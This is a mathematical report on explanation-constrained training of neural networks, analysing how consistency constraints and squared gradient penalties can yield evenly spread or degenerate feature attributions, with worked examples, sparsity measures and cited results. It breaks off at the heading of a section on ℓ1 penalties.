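# Evenly spread explanations in explanation-constrained training, and ℓ1 regularisation as a remedy

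## Explanations as a training target, and when an explanation is degenerate

Explanation-constrained training is a family of methods that train neural networks to predict well and to give explanations that meet a stated condition. Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters, often millions of them, until its outputs fit a set of labelled examples. The resulting network can be very accurate, but nobody can tell from the parameters why a particular input led to a particular output. Researchers have developed methods that compute an explanation for each prediction after it is made, and some have also built a requirement on the explanation into training. The requirement may be specific, as when an expert knows that certain features should not affect the answer, or general, such as that the explanation should stay the same when the input barely changes.

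A network can sometimes meet general requirements on explanations by giving every feature about the same weight, which doesn't show which features the prediction depends on. One remedy is an ℓ1 penalty, an extra training term that grows with the sum of the absolute values of the explanation's entries and tends to push small entries to zero.

### Attributions and how to compute them

An attribution is a list of numbers, one per input feature, stating how much each feature contributed to a prediction. For a model with four features, two possible attributions are

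$$(0.97,\ 0.01,\ 0.01,\ 0.01) \quad\text{and}\quad (0.25,\ 0.25,\ 0.25,\ 0.25).$$

A reader can see from the list that starts with 0.97 that the model relied almost entirely on feature 1. The even list does not single out any feature. It is a diffuse attribution, meaning that it spreads its weight nearly evenly over all features, whether or not the model uses them evenly.

Let $F(x) = 0.97x_1 + 0.01x_2 + 0.01x_3 + 0.01x_4$ and $G(x) = 0.25(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4)$ be two linear models. Both output 1 for the input (1, 1, 1, 1), so the prediction alone does not distinguish them. But setting feature 1 to zero reduces the output of F to 0.03 and that of G only to 0.75.

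The cheapest attribution to compute is the input gradient, the derivative of the model's output with respect to each input feature:

$$\nabla_x f(x) = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_D}\right).$$

For a linear model it is the list of coefficients, so F gives the concentrated list and G the even one. For a network it differs from input to input. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) treats it as a first-order description of the model's behaviour near x, in which large entries mark the features that would change the prediction if altered.

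The gradient only describes the immediate neighbourhood, and this can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-feature example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore 0, although the output would be 0 instead of 1 if the feature were absent. Their own method, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a baseline x′ that stands for absence (a black image, say) and adds up the gradients along the straight line between the two:

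$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In the one-feature example with baseline 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half. The integral is therefore ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, equal to the change in output. In general, integrated gradients satisfy completeness, meaning that the attributions sum to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline.

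Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the features. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with the function min(x₁, x₂), the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 3). Integrated gradients assign the whole change to x₁, because x₁ is smaller than x₂ all along the path from the baseline to the input. The Shapley method, which averages a feature's effect over every order of switching the features on, assigns ½ to each. Both attributions sum to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of them is somewhat subjective. So even for a fixed model, whether an attribution is concentrated or evenly spread depends partly on the method.

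Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based the widely used SHAP attributions on Shapley values. Their "local accuracy" property corresponds to completeness. Their "consistency" property requires that a feature's attribution not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. This property is unrelated to the consistency constraint below, which concerns agreement between attributions.

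### Putting the explanation into the loss

Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the network is doing. The task loss is the ordinary one for correct predictions, such as cross-entropy, which is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Explanation-constrained training adds a second term:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{expl}}(\theta).$$

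Here θ denotes the network's parameters, and λ weights the explanation term relative to accuracy. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, calls the same idea explanation regularisation. The content of $L_{\text{expl}}$ matters most, and three kinds of constraint are common enough to need separate treatment.

**Small gradients on irrelevant features.** Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez ask an annotator to mark what the model should ignore. The marks form a mask A with one entry per example n and feature d: $A_{nd} = 1$ means that feature d should be irrelevant to the prediction for example n, and 0 means no opinion. With K classes, true labels $y_{nk}$ and predicted probabilities $\hat y_{nk}$, the loss is

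$$L = \sum_{n,k} -y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat y_{nk}\right)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2.$$

The first term is the cross-entropy, and the last is a standard penalty on large parameters. The middle term penalises the square of the input gradient wherever the mask is 1 and ignores the gradient elsewhere. If the mask is all zeros, the term vanishes. If it is all ones, the term pushes every gradient towards zero, which encourages a smooth model but doesn't specify which features matter. Ross and colleagues considered enlarging the gradients of relevant features instead, but decided against it because even a relevant feature should have a small gradient far from a decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be.

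They tested the loss on Decoy MNIST, a modified version of the standard MNIST dataset of handwritten digit images. On ordinary MNIST, their small network scored 98% in training and 96% on test images. Decoy MNIST adds a 4×4 grey swatch to a randomly chosen corner of each image. The swatch's shade encoded the digit in the training images (255 − 25y for digit y) but was random in the test images. The network learned to rely on the swatch, so training accuracy rose to 99.6% and test accuracy dropped to 55%. When they set the mask to 1 on the swatch pixels and trained again, test accuracy returned to the level of ordinary MNIST.

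This is good evidence that a penalty on explanations can change what a model relies on, because the accuracy figure does not depend on any explanation method. But the case was an easy one, since the experimenters had planted the swatch themselves and knew where to put the ones. The weight λ₁ also matters. They recommend raising it until the explanation term and the cross-entropy are roughly equal, and report that far above this point the network does no better than guessing.

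**Attributions matched to a marked region.** The annotator marks what the model should use, and the loss measures how far the attribution departs from the marks. An even attribution does badly on this loss unless the marks cover nearly everything. However, *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) reports that training on the task and explanation losses jointly leaves the explanation loss well above the level reached by training on it alone. Even when the network was trained only on the explanation loss, using some attribution techniques in that loss improved the match with the human marks only for the technique used. Attributions from the other techniques did not become more plausible. Constraining one technique's attributions therefore does not necessarily show whether the model has changed in the intended way.

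**Consistency.** A consistency constraint requires that attributions agree across changed copies of an input, similar inputs or different explanation methods. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, write one version of it, which they name stability, as the demand that

$$\max_{x' \in N(x,\varepsilon)} \big\|\mathrm{IG}(x') - \mathrm{IG}(x)\big\|_1$$

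be small. In words: look at every input x′ within a small distance ε of x, add up how much the attributions change, and take the worst case. No annotator is needed, which is a large part of the appeal.

But the formula does not specify which features the attribution must or must not pick out, so a procedure that returned (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) for every input would get a perfect score of zero. Integrated gradients cannot do exactly this, because completeness requires the total attribution to follow the output. However, an even split of that total can be as stable as any other, and a mathematical argument shows when training will favour it.

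### Degenerate explanations, and even ones that are true

A degenerate explanation is one that satisfies the constraint without showing which features the prediction depends on. Evenness alone does not make an explanation degenerate. For example, the list (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) is a degenerate explanation of F but the correct explanation of G.

Real models can be like G. One example is the logistic model Sigmoid(x₁ + x₂ + …) that Sundararajan and colleagues mention, where swapping two features never changes the output. If the features also have equal values in the input and in the baseline, a sensible method has to give them equal attributions. Sometimes a designer even wants evenly spread attributions. *Shapley Explanation Networks* (2021) describes a penalty on the largest attribution, intended for settings where an attacker might tamper with any one sensor, so the model should not rely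 heavily on any of them. The penalty changes the model while the explanation method stays the same, so the flatter attributions reflect a real change in the model.

One way an attribution can be degenerate is if a separate component produces it, rather than software computing it directly from the model. That component's training may not tie the explanation to the prediction. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gives the example of a text generator that learns to write explanations from human examples, with no guarantee that they reflect the model's reasoning. Such a component could attach the even list to F, and nobody would notice from the list that it didn't reflect F's reasoning.

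The other way needs no separate component. Suppose the flat function above, $H(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1)$, takes three more inputs, x₂, x₃ and x₄, and ignores them. At the input (2, 1, 1, 1) the gradient is (0, 0, 0, 0), and it stays zero under any small change of the input, so it perfectly satisfies a consistency constraint on gradients. Yet the prediction depends only on feature 1, as shown by integrated gradients from a zero baseline, which are (1, 0, 0, 0). A strong gradient penalty can push networks towards this kind of explanation. In his thesis, Ross trained a small network on a two-dimensional problem with a penalty on squared input gradients. Once the penalty far outweighed the cross-entropy, training began to drive the gradients to zero in some regions, usually near the edge of the data.

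A model's auditor needs to know whether an even attribution is true or degenerate. Suppose that a bank uses a four-feature model to approve loans and that feature 1 is the applicant's postcode. Chalasani and colleagues point out that customers, data scientists and regulators would all like to know the reason for a decision in simple terms. The auditor receives the even list. If the model is G, the list is accurate, and the auditor can argue about whether a quarter is too much weight for postcode. If the model is F, the bank is lending almost entirely by postcode, and the auditor can't tell this from the list. The explanation must then be discarded, whereas a shorter explanation of G would be false unless the model itself were changed.

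Ross retells a medical case in which a rule-based system learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care, but a model that acted on it would have endangered them. The developers caught the problem because they could read the rule. They could not have caught it from an attribution that gave asthma the same weight as every other item in the record.

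### Measuring concentration

Four measures recur in the experimental literature. Two of them are norms, i.e. ways of measuring the size of a list v:

$$\|v\|_1 = \sum_i |v_i|, \qquad \|v\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}.$$

*The Neural LASSO* (Ross, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2017) defines the effective number of features as the number of features whose gradient magnitude is at least one tenth of the largest for a given input, averaged over all inputs.

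The Gini index, which economists use for inequality of wealth, needs the entries without their signs and in ascending order, $c_{(1)} \le \dots \le c_{(N)}$. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, give it as

$$\mathrm{Gini}(c) = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{c_{(k)}}{\|c\|_1}\cdot\frac{N - k + \tfrac12}{N}.$$

The index is 0 when all entries are equal and nears 1 when one entry out of many holds the whole total. With only four features, the maximum is 0.75. For the concentrated list, the three small entries contribute 0.01 × (0.875 + 0.625 + 0.375) = 0.01875 to the sum, and the large one contributes 0.97 × 0.125 = 0.12125. The sum is 0.14, so the index is 1 − 2 × 0.14 = 0.72.

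| Measure | (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 norm | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ℓ2 norm | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Effective number of features | 1 | 4 |
| Gini index | 0.72 | 0.00 |

As the top row shows, the two lists have the same ℓ1 norm, so an ℓ1 penalty alone does not favour the less diffuse one. Hurley and Rickard make the same point with [0, 1, 3, 5] and [0, 2, 3, 4], which both add up to 9 but have Gini indices of 0.47 and 0.36. If an ℓ1 gradient penalty concentrates attributions, it must do so through its interaction with the task loss.

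The ℓ2 row shows a worse problem for penalties on squared gradients: for a fixed total, they are lower for more evenly spread explanations. With a mask of all ones, the explanation term in *Right for the Right Reasons* is a squared ℓ2 norm, which is 0.94 for the concentrated list and 0.25 for the even one.

Both norms also shrink when every entry shrinks. Halving all the gradients halves the ℓ1 norm but leaves the Gini index and the effective number unchanged, so a fall in the ℓ1 norm is not evidence of concentration. Hurley and Rickard compared fifteen measures against six criteria, including scale invariance, and only the Gini index met all six.

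However, adding features with zero weight raises the index. Chalasani and colleagues encountered this problem with MNIST, where most of each image is black and ordinary training already yields a high value. They therefore report the gain over an ordinarily trained network instead of the raw index, and this gain is the figure to look for in any comparison on images. The effective number has a cruder defect because it uses a cutoff. It would exclude a hundred features just below one tenth of the largest, however much they matter together.

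### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model's prediction depends on. The even list is faithful to G but not to F, regardless of how a reader interprets it.

Plausibility is how closely an explanation matches what a person expects or has marked as relevant. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes a plausible interpretation as a convincing one, regardless of whether the model was correct or the interpretation is faithful.

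Either can occur without the other, and *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* warns that when an explanation has legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case. A loan officer who received (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) as an explanation of G would have little reason to doubt it, whereas an even attribution would at least look uninformative. The four measures of concentration would not show that the explanation is wrong either, because all four are computed from the attribution alone. Finding the error requires running the model with feature 1 set to zero and seeing that the output is still 0.75.

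## Mathematical analysis: why diffuse attributions can satisfy a consistency constraint

A consistency constraint compares attributions with one another, not with how the model responds when a feature changes. Whether it leads to diffuse attributions therefore depends on the rest of the loss and on how the loss measures disagreement. The derivations and worked numbers below are original to this report unless a source is cited, and all of them can be checked by hand.

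### Exact consistency does not fix the weights

In its strictest form, the constraint requires the input gradient to be the same at every input. A constant function satisfies it because its gradient is zero everywhere. So does any linear function, because its gradient is its list of coefficients. The models F and G, with coefficients (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) and (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), therefore both get a perfect score.

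Conversely, a function whose gradient never changes must be linear, apart from an added constant. Strict consistency therefore rules out curved functions but does not restrict the coefficients. ReLU networks behave similarly on a small scale because they consist of linear pieces. At an input well inside one piece, small changes to the input do not change the gradient, whatever the gradient's entries are.

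Consistency on its own is therefore neutral between F and G. Four further conditions tip the balance towards G.

### One explanation for many inputs

Suppose that exactly one of d features is relevant for each input, and that each feature is the relevant one equally often. The correct attribution for an input is then a list $e_j$ with a 1 for the relevant feature j and 0 elsewhere. Now suppose that consistency forces the same list a on all inputs. Its expected squared error is

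$$\mathbb{E}\,\|e_j - a\|_2^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{d}\left[\tfrac1d(1-a_i)^2 + \left(1-\tfrac1d\right)a_i^2\right].$$

Each term is smallest at $a_i = 1/d$, so the best single list is the even one, and its expected error is $1 - 1/d$. For d = 4 this is 0.75. A list with all its weight on feature 1 has an error of 0 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise (one entry is too high by 1 and another too low by 1), which averages to 1.5.

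| The same list for every input | Expected squared error | Expected ℓ1 distance |
|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |

Under ℓ1 distance, the first two lists tie, as do all lists of non-negative entries that sum to 1. Each has an expected distance of $2(1 - 1/d)$, and the list of zeros does better than any of them. The preference for the even list therefore comes from squaring the errors, which makes one large error count more than several small ones with the same total.

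The evenness also comes from the assumption that all features are relevant equally often. If feature 1 is relevant for 70% of inputs and the others for 10% each, the list that minimises squared error is (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). This list accurately summarises the dataset but does not correctly explain any single prediction.

Training usually adds consistency as a penalty instead of enforcing it exactly. Let $a_j$ be the attribution for inputs on which feature j is relevant, and let the loss be the squared error plus μ times the squared distance of the attributions from their average. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

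$$a_j = \frac{e_j + \mu\,(1/d, \dots, 1/d)}{1+\mu}.$$

With d = 4 and μ = 1, the relevant feature gets 0.625 and each of the others gets 0.125. With μ = 9, the relevant feature gets 0.325 and each of the others gets 0.225. The Gini index is 0.75 without the penalty, 0.375 with μ = 1 and 0.075 with μ = 9, while the effective number of features rises from 1 to 4 in both penalised cases. But the relevant feature still has the largest entry for any finite μ, so a reader who looks only at the ranking can still identify it.

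How often real constraints create this situation depends on which attributions they compare. If they compare an image with slightly noisy copies of itself, the relevant pixels are the same each time, so there is no conflict to average out. The conflict arises when a constraint links similar-looking inputs whose predictions depend on different features, or when it requires agreement between two explanation methods that pick out different features. The correct lists $e_j$ are also unavailable in ordinary training, so only the task loss can move the attributions away from the average.

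### A fixed total and a squared penalty

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions at some value c. Write each entry as its equal share plus a deviation, $a_i = c/d + r_i$, where the deviations sum to zero. Then

$$\sum_i a_i^2 = \frac{c^2}{d} + \sum_i r_i^2,$$

so a squared ℓ2 penalty is smallest when every deviation is zero and every feature has c/d. An ℓ1 penalty, by contrast, is the same for every list of non-negative entries with that sum.

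The same algebra applies to consistency. If a small change in the input changes the total from c to c + Δ, the attributions must change by Δ in total, so the sum of their absolute changes is at least |Δ|. An even split and a split in the fixed proportions 97:1:1:1 both achieve this minimum, so they tie if the loss measures change in ℓ1, as the stability formula of Chalasani and colleagues does. If the loss measures change in ℓ2, the even split changes by $|\Delta|/\sqrt d$, the smallest value possible. With four features, that is 0.5|Δ|, against 0.97|Δ| for the concentrated split.

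Whether the constraint rewards diffuse attributions also depends on how a "small change" is defined. For a linear model with coefficients w, the integrated gradient of feature i changes by $w_i\delta_i$ when the feature changes by $\delta_i$. If each feature can change by up to ε separately, the worst-case ℓ1 change is $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, which equals ε for both F and G. If instead the ℓ2 norm of the total change is at most ε, the worst case is $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$, or 0.97ε for F and 0.5ε for G. The same formula therefore rewards diffuse attributions when the ℓ2 norm is bounded, but not when each feature is bounded separately.

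### Shifts and flips of an image

For images, consistency usually means that the attribution map should move with the picture. If the dog moves ten pixels to the left, the highlighted area should move with it. *DAVE* (2026), which computes attributions for vision transformers, states this criterion for small spatial transformations τ. In symbols, the attribution map A should satisfy

$$A(\tau x) = \tau A(x).$$

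An even map passes this test on every image, including random noise, because shifting or mirroring the map leaves it unchanged. This is exact for flips and for shifts that wrap around the edge, but shifts that bring in a blank border cause a small error there.

The test does exclude other fixed explanations. Take a row of four pixels with the attribution (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01). Mirroring the row should turn it into (0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.97), so a procedure that returns the first list for every input fails. A map that is the same for all images passes for all wrap-around shifts only if it equals every shifted version of itself, which means all its entries are equal. With flips alone, any symmetric map passes, for example (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1), which looks plausible for photographs with the subject in the middle.

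Under shifts, the even map is therefore the only explanation that can get a perfect score without depending on the image. But a map that correctly follows the object scores just as well, so training need not produce the even one. *Self-supervised Equivariant Attention Mechanism for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2020) uses a penalty of this kind on class activation maps, which show where in an image a network finds evidence for a class. Its maps covered more of the object and marked less of the background. This is evidence that collapse to an even map is not inevitable, although the method also includes a module that revises each map using learned similarities between pixels, so the result does not isolate the penalty's effect.

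### Duplicate features

Suppose k features always have the same value in the training data. A linear model's predictions on these data then depend on their coefficients only through the sum s. A ridge penalty, the sum of the squared coefficients, is smallest when each coefficient is s/k, by the same algebra as for a fixed total. If the four inputs of F and G are copies of one another, both models fit the training data equally well, and a ridge penalty favours G. An ℓ1 penalty does not favour equal coefficients in this way.

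In this case the even attribution is accurate, because the penalty has changed the model. This change may or may not be desirable, because F and G behave differently when the copies disagree.

Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, prove a result of this kind for random input noise instead of an explicit ridge penalty. They consider a regression with D irrelevant features that equal the target exactly in the training data and one relevant feature that equals the target plus noise of variance 1/K. To discourage reliance on the irrelevant features, training adds Gaussian noise of variance 1 to each of them. If the weights sum to 1, the expected squared error is

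$$\sum_{i=1}^{D} w_i^2 + \frac{w_{D+1}^2}{K},$$

so the noise has the same effect as a ridge-type penalty. Their solution gives each irrelevant feature a weight of 1/(D + K) and the relevant one K/(D + K).

With K = 4, the relevant feature has half of the total weight when there are four irrelevant features, but only 4% when there are 96. The noise makes each irrelevant feature less useful on its own, but the model can recover the target almost perfectly by averaging over many noisy copies.

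The result also shows that the effective number of features can be small even when most of the weight is on irrelevant features. With K = 20 and 980 irrelevant features, the relevant feature has a weight of 0.02 and each irrelevant feature has a weight of 0.001. The irrelevant features account for 98% of the weight, but each is below one tenth of the maximum, so the effective number of features is 1.

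### Losses that do not reward the even spread

Not every measure of agreement has this weakness. Centred correlation subtracts the average entry from each list before comparing them:

$$\mathrm{corr}(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\|a-\bar a\|_2\,\|b-\bar b\|_2}.$$

If all the values in a list are equal, subtracting their average leaves only zeros, so the formula becomes 0/0. Software that adds a small constant to the denominator returns 0, which is also the score for two unrelated lists.

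In the example with four equally frequent relevant features, uncentred cosine similarity gives the even list 0.5 on every input, while a list that always names feature 1 averages 0.25. With centred correlation, the second list scores 1 when it is right and −1/3 when it is wrong, so it averages 0, as does any other fixed list that isn't even.

Centred correlation ignores the overall size of the differences between attributions. The list (0.2503, 0.2499, 0.2499, 0.2499) correlates perfectly with (1, 0, 0, 0), although its entries are nearly equal. Training with a correlation-based loss can therefore preserve the ranking of features while almost eliminating the contrast between them.

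Ross and colleagues' constraint penalises large gradients on features that an annotator has marked as irrelevant. If features 2, 3 and 4 are marked, the sum of their squared gradients is 0.0003 for F and 0.1875 for G, so G's even spread is penalised more heavily. But this constraint has a different loophole, because a gradient that is zero everywhere scores 0, which is better than either. As Heo and colleagues point out, reducing all importance scores also reduces those of the irrelevant features.

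They found signs of this in a harder version of Decoy MNIST, in which a simple coloured pattern that reveals the label fills half of the image and the two halves swap places at random. Gradient regularisation reduced the median size of the decoy gradient to 0.0023. But the decoy gradient was still 0.26 times as large as the digit gradient, so the digit gradient had also become tiny. Interval bound training, which calculates the range of outputs that changes in the decoy pixels can produce and trains the network on the worst of them, gave a much larger decoy gradient of 6.7, but this was only 0.05 times as large as the digit gradient.

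The first network's penalty was about 3,000 times lower than the second's, but its ratio was worse. Their test accuracies were similar, at 72.5% and 68.1%, while training with both losses reached 96.9%. Heo and colleagues say that excessive smoothing is the likely cause of the small digit gradients.

### How far the task loss helps

Most of these solutions reduce accuracy, so the task loss should exclude them. The clearest case is the constant function, which can't exceed 10% accuracy with ten equally common classes. Training would settle on it only if the explanation term far outweighed the task loss.

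The even spread is harder to exclude when features are correlated. Let the target be $x_1$, and let the four features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ with one another. A linear model whose coefficients sum to 1 then has an expected squared error of

$$(1-\rho)\,\|w - e_1\|_2^2,$$

which is 0.0012(1 − ρ) for F and 0.75(1 − ρ) for G. If the loss also includes λ times the sum of squared gradients, G has the lower total once λ exceeds about 1.08(1 − ρ).

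With independent features, that threshold is 1.08, but at that λ both models have a higher loss than a model that always outputs 0, whose total is 1. So with independent features, a squared penalty shrinks the weight on feature 1 and never spreads it. With a correlation of 0.99, however, G has a lower loss than F once λ exceeds only about 0.011. Neighbouring pixels tend to be strongly correlated, and so do many columns in a bank's records, so the task loss cannot be relied on to prevent diffuse attributions in practice.

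Classification leaves even more freedom, because the task only determines which side of a boundary each input is on. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, proved that for any classifier with two classes, there is another that assigns the same labels everywhere and whose gradients can be chosen freely outside an arbitrarily thin zone around the boundary. To construct it, they take an unrelated function with the desired gradients and add a constant in each region, which makes the function's sign match the label without changing its gradients.

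Their construction can produce a fully degenerate explanation. Let the features lie between −1 and 1, let the class be the sign of $x_1$, and define, for a small number η,

$$h(x) = \min\!\left(1, \tfrac{|x_1|}{\eta}\right)\Big(10\,\mathrm{sign}(x_1) + 0.25\,(x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4)\Big).$$

The second bracket always has the sign of $x_1$, because 10 is larger than anything the four features can add, so the class depends on feature 1 alone. But wherever $|x_1|$ is greater than η, the gradient is exactly (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). The output there is at least 9 in absolute value, so the cross-entropy is at most about 0.0001. If no training inputs fall inside the thin zone, this model has almost no task loss and satisfies gradient consistency perfectly, but its gradients do not show that only feature 1 matters for the class. Integrated gradients would show this. At (1, 1, 1, 1), with a baseline of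 zeros, they are about (10.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25).

Training may not find such a function, even though one exists. Black and colleagues do show that trained networks with similar accuracy can have different attributions. On the German Credit dataset, where the task is to predict credit risk, such models agreed on average on fewer than two of their five most important features. The task therefore did not determine the attributions, but this result doesn't show that they became more even during training.

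### Zero gradients at the training points only

A model can also easily satisfy a constraint on gradients at the training points and violate it between them. Suppose that all training inputs have whole-number values of $x_2$ and that the target is $x_1$. The function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 1 - \cos(2\pi x_2)$ fits every training example exactly, and its gradient at each of them is (1, 0), so feature 2 appears irrelevant. But changing $x_2$ from 0 to 0.5 raises the output by 2.

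Heo and colleagues analyse this problem for Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions that one can update with data. They take a regression with two features, the second of which is a shortcut that the model should ignore, and add the information that the derivative with respect to it is zero at every training point. They then derive a lower bound on how much the fitted function still changes when the second feature changes by δ:

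$$f(x_1, x_2+\delta) - f(x_1,x_2) \;\ge\; \frac{2\delta\alpha}{\beta}\,\Theta\!\left(x_1^2x_2^6 + \delta x_1^2x_2^5\right).$$

Here Θ indicates only the order of growth, and α/β is the average of a quantity that is large for functions that vary quickly and small for smooth ones. The remaining dependence on the shortcut therefore becomes small only if all the functions considered are very smooth, including in the feature the model is supposed to use. Because the proof uses several approximations, including that δ is much smaller than the distance to the training points, the exact powers in the formula are less reliable than the factor α/β.

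A small experiment by Heo and colleagues supports this conclusion. They trained a three-layer network on two-dimensional data and penalised the gradient with respect to the vertical coordinate. Without a penalty on large parameters, the decision boundary was vertical near the training points, as intended, but curved elsewhere. A strong parameter penalty straightened it. Interval bound training produced nearly vertical boundaries without that penalty, because it tests how the output responds across a range of input changes, not only at one point.

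A consistency constraint that covers a neighbourhood of each input partly closes this gap. In the cosine example, moving $x_2$ by only 0.05 raises its derivative from 0 to about 1.9, which the constraint would detect. But the constraint would miss a function that is flat throughout each neighbourhood and changes only between neighbourhoods.

### How many functions a constraint excludes

These cases raise the question of how much a constraint on explanations accomplishes in general. Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, approach it by asking which functions remain available to training. They define an explanation loss that is zero when a model's explanation satisfies the constraint, and count a function as admissible if its average explanation loss is at most a chosen threshold. Suppose that training picks the function h with the fewest training errors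 among those that meet the threshold on a sample of k examples. With high probability, its error on new data then obeys

$$\mathrm{err}(h) \;\le\; E_{\text{best}} + 2C_n + s_n.$$

Here $E_{\text{best}}$ is the error of the best admissible function, and $C_n$ is the Rademacher complexity of the admissible functions, which measures how well they can fit random labels on n examples. The last term, $s_n$, accounts for the random choice of the n labelled examples and shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. Because k examples give only an estimate of the average explanation loss, the theorem uses a slightly stricter threshold in the first term and a slightly looser one in the second. A constraint helps when it lowers the complexity without excluding all the accurate functions.

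A constraint that specifies a target gradient can greatly reduce the complexity bound. Pukdee and colleagues consider linear models with inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, and require the gradient to lie within an angle τ of the target. In high dimensions, this multiplies the bound by about sin τ. With 10,000 features and an angle of 0.1 radians (just under 6 degrees), the bound falls to about a tenth of its former value. For networks with one hidden layer of m units, where B limits the total output weight, their bound improves on the standard one only if the permitted difference between the gradient and the target is below 2B/(3m), which is very small for wide networks.

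Consistency restricts models far less by this measure. Every linear model satisfies it exactly, so the constraint leaves the set of available linear models and its complexity unchanged. For networks, strict consistency excludes all curved functions but allows every linear one, whichever features it uses. A target gradient is the opposite extreme because, as Pukdee and colleagues note, a linear model's gradient at a single point identifies its gradient everywhere.

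A large reduction in complexity does not guarantee a good explanation either, because the factor sin τ does not depend on where the target points. An even target excludes as many functions as the correct one. The two targets differ in the first term of the bound. If the class is the sign of $x_1$ and there are four features, a linear classifier with even weights is wrong on a third of the sphere. If the features were correlated strongly enough, this error would be much smaller and the bound would be nearly the same for both targets.

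Pukdee and colleagues' framework also clarifies when a constraint checked on some inputs can hold on others. If the requirements at different inputs are unrelated, meeting them on a sample gives no evidence that the model meets them elsewhere. Even a well-behaved constraint may carry over poorly. In a regression experiment with one-hidden-layer networks and 20 examples with known gradients, adding the explanation loss as a penalty left the gradients on new inputs further from the target than their proposed method did. That method alternates between fitting the labels and moving the model towards one that satisfies the constraint.

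### Explanations that do not determine the prediction

One further test needs no correct attribution for comparison. It asks whether somebody who saw only the explanation could work out the prediction. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, call this property consistency, but they mean something different from a consistency constraint. In their sense, an explanation method is consistent if inputs with the same explanation also have the same prediction. Their score for an input x is the probability that another input with the same explanation e gets the same prediction,

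$$m^c(x) = \Pr\big(f(x') = f(x)\,\big|\,e(x') = e(x)\big),$$

and the overall score is the average over all inputs.

A method that returns the same explanation for every input satisfies any requirement that attributions stay the same. The condition e(x′) = e(x) then always holds, so it carries no information. If the model predicts class y for a share $p_y$ of inputs, the overall score is $\sum_y p_y^2$, or 0.1 for ten equally common classes. This is the success rate of someone who ignores the explanation and guesses each class as often as the model predicts it. The score must be compared with this baseline, because a useless explanation still scores 0.82 when two classes are split 90 to 10.

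A low score does not prove that an explanation is false, though. If a threshold turns F's output into a class, F's gradient is the same for every input and gets the baseline score, even though it correctly describes which features F uses. Dasgupta and colleagues observe that a gradient determines a function only up to an added constant, so it always leaves out some information about the output.

A high score also does not prove that an explanation is informative. They show that SHAP attributions have perfect consistency in their sense, because the attributions sum to the model's output minus a fixed number. Two inputs with the same attributions must therefore have the same output. This argument uses only the sum, so splitting the same total c evenly across all d features, with c/d for each, would also get a perfect score.

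One of their experiments includes a method similar to the even split. They trained a linear model to classify movie reviews as positive or negative and compared four methods that explain predictions by highlighting words. Highlighting the word with the largest coefficient scored 0.69, and always highlighting the first word scored 0.37. The method similar to the even split highlighted every word in the review. Its score is 1.0 by definition, because the full text determines the prediction. Their estimate from samples of 1,000 reviews was 0.0, because no two reviews had the same explanation, so the estimator had nothing to compare.

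## Mathematical analysis: what an ℓ1 penalty on gradients changes and what it cannot change

A squared penalty rewards even spreading, but an ℓ1 penalty by itself rewards neither even spreading nor concentration. Any concentration has to come from the trade-off between the penalty and the task loss. This is clearest in linear regression.

### A constant pull and a shrinking one

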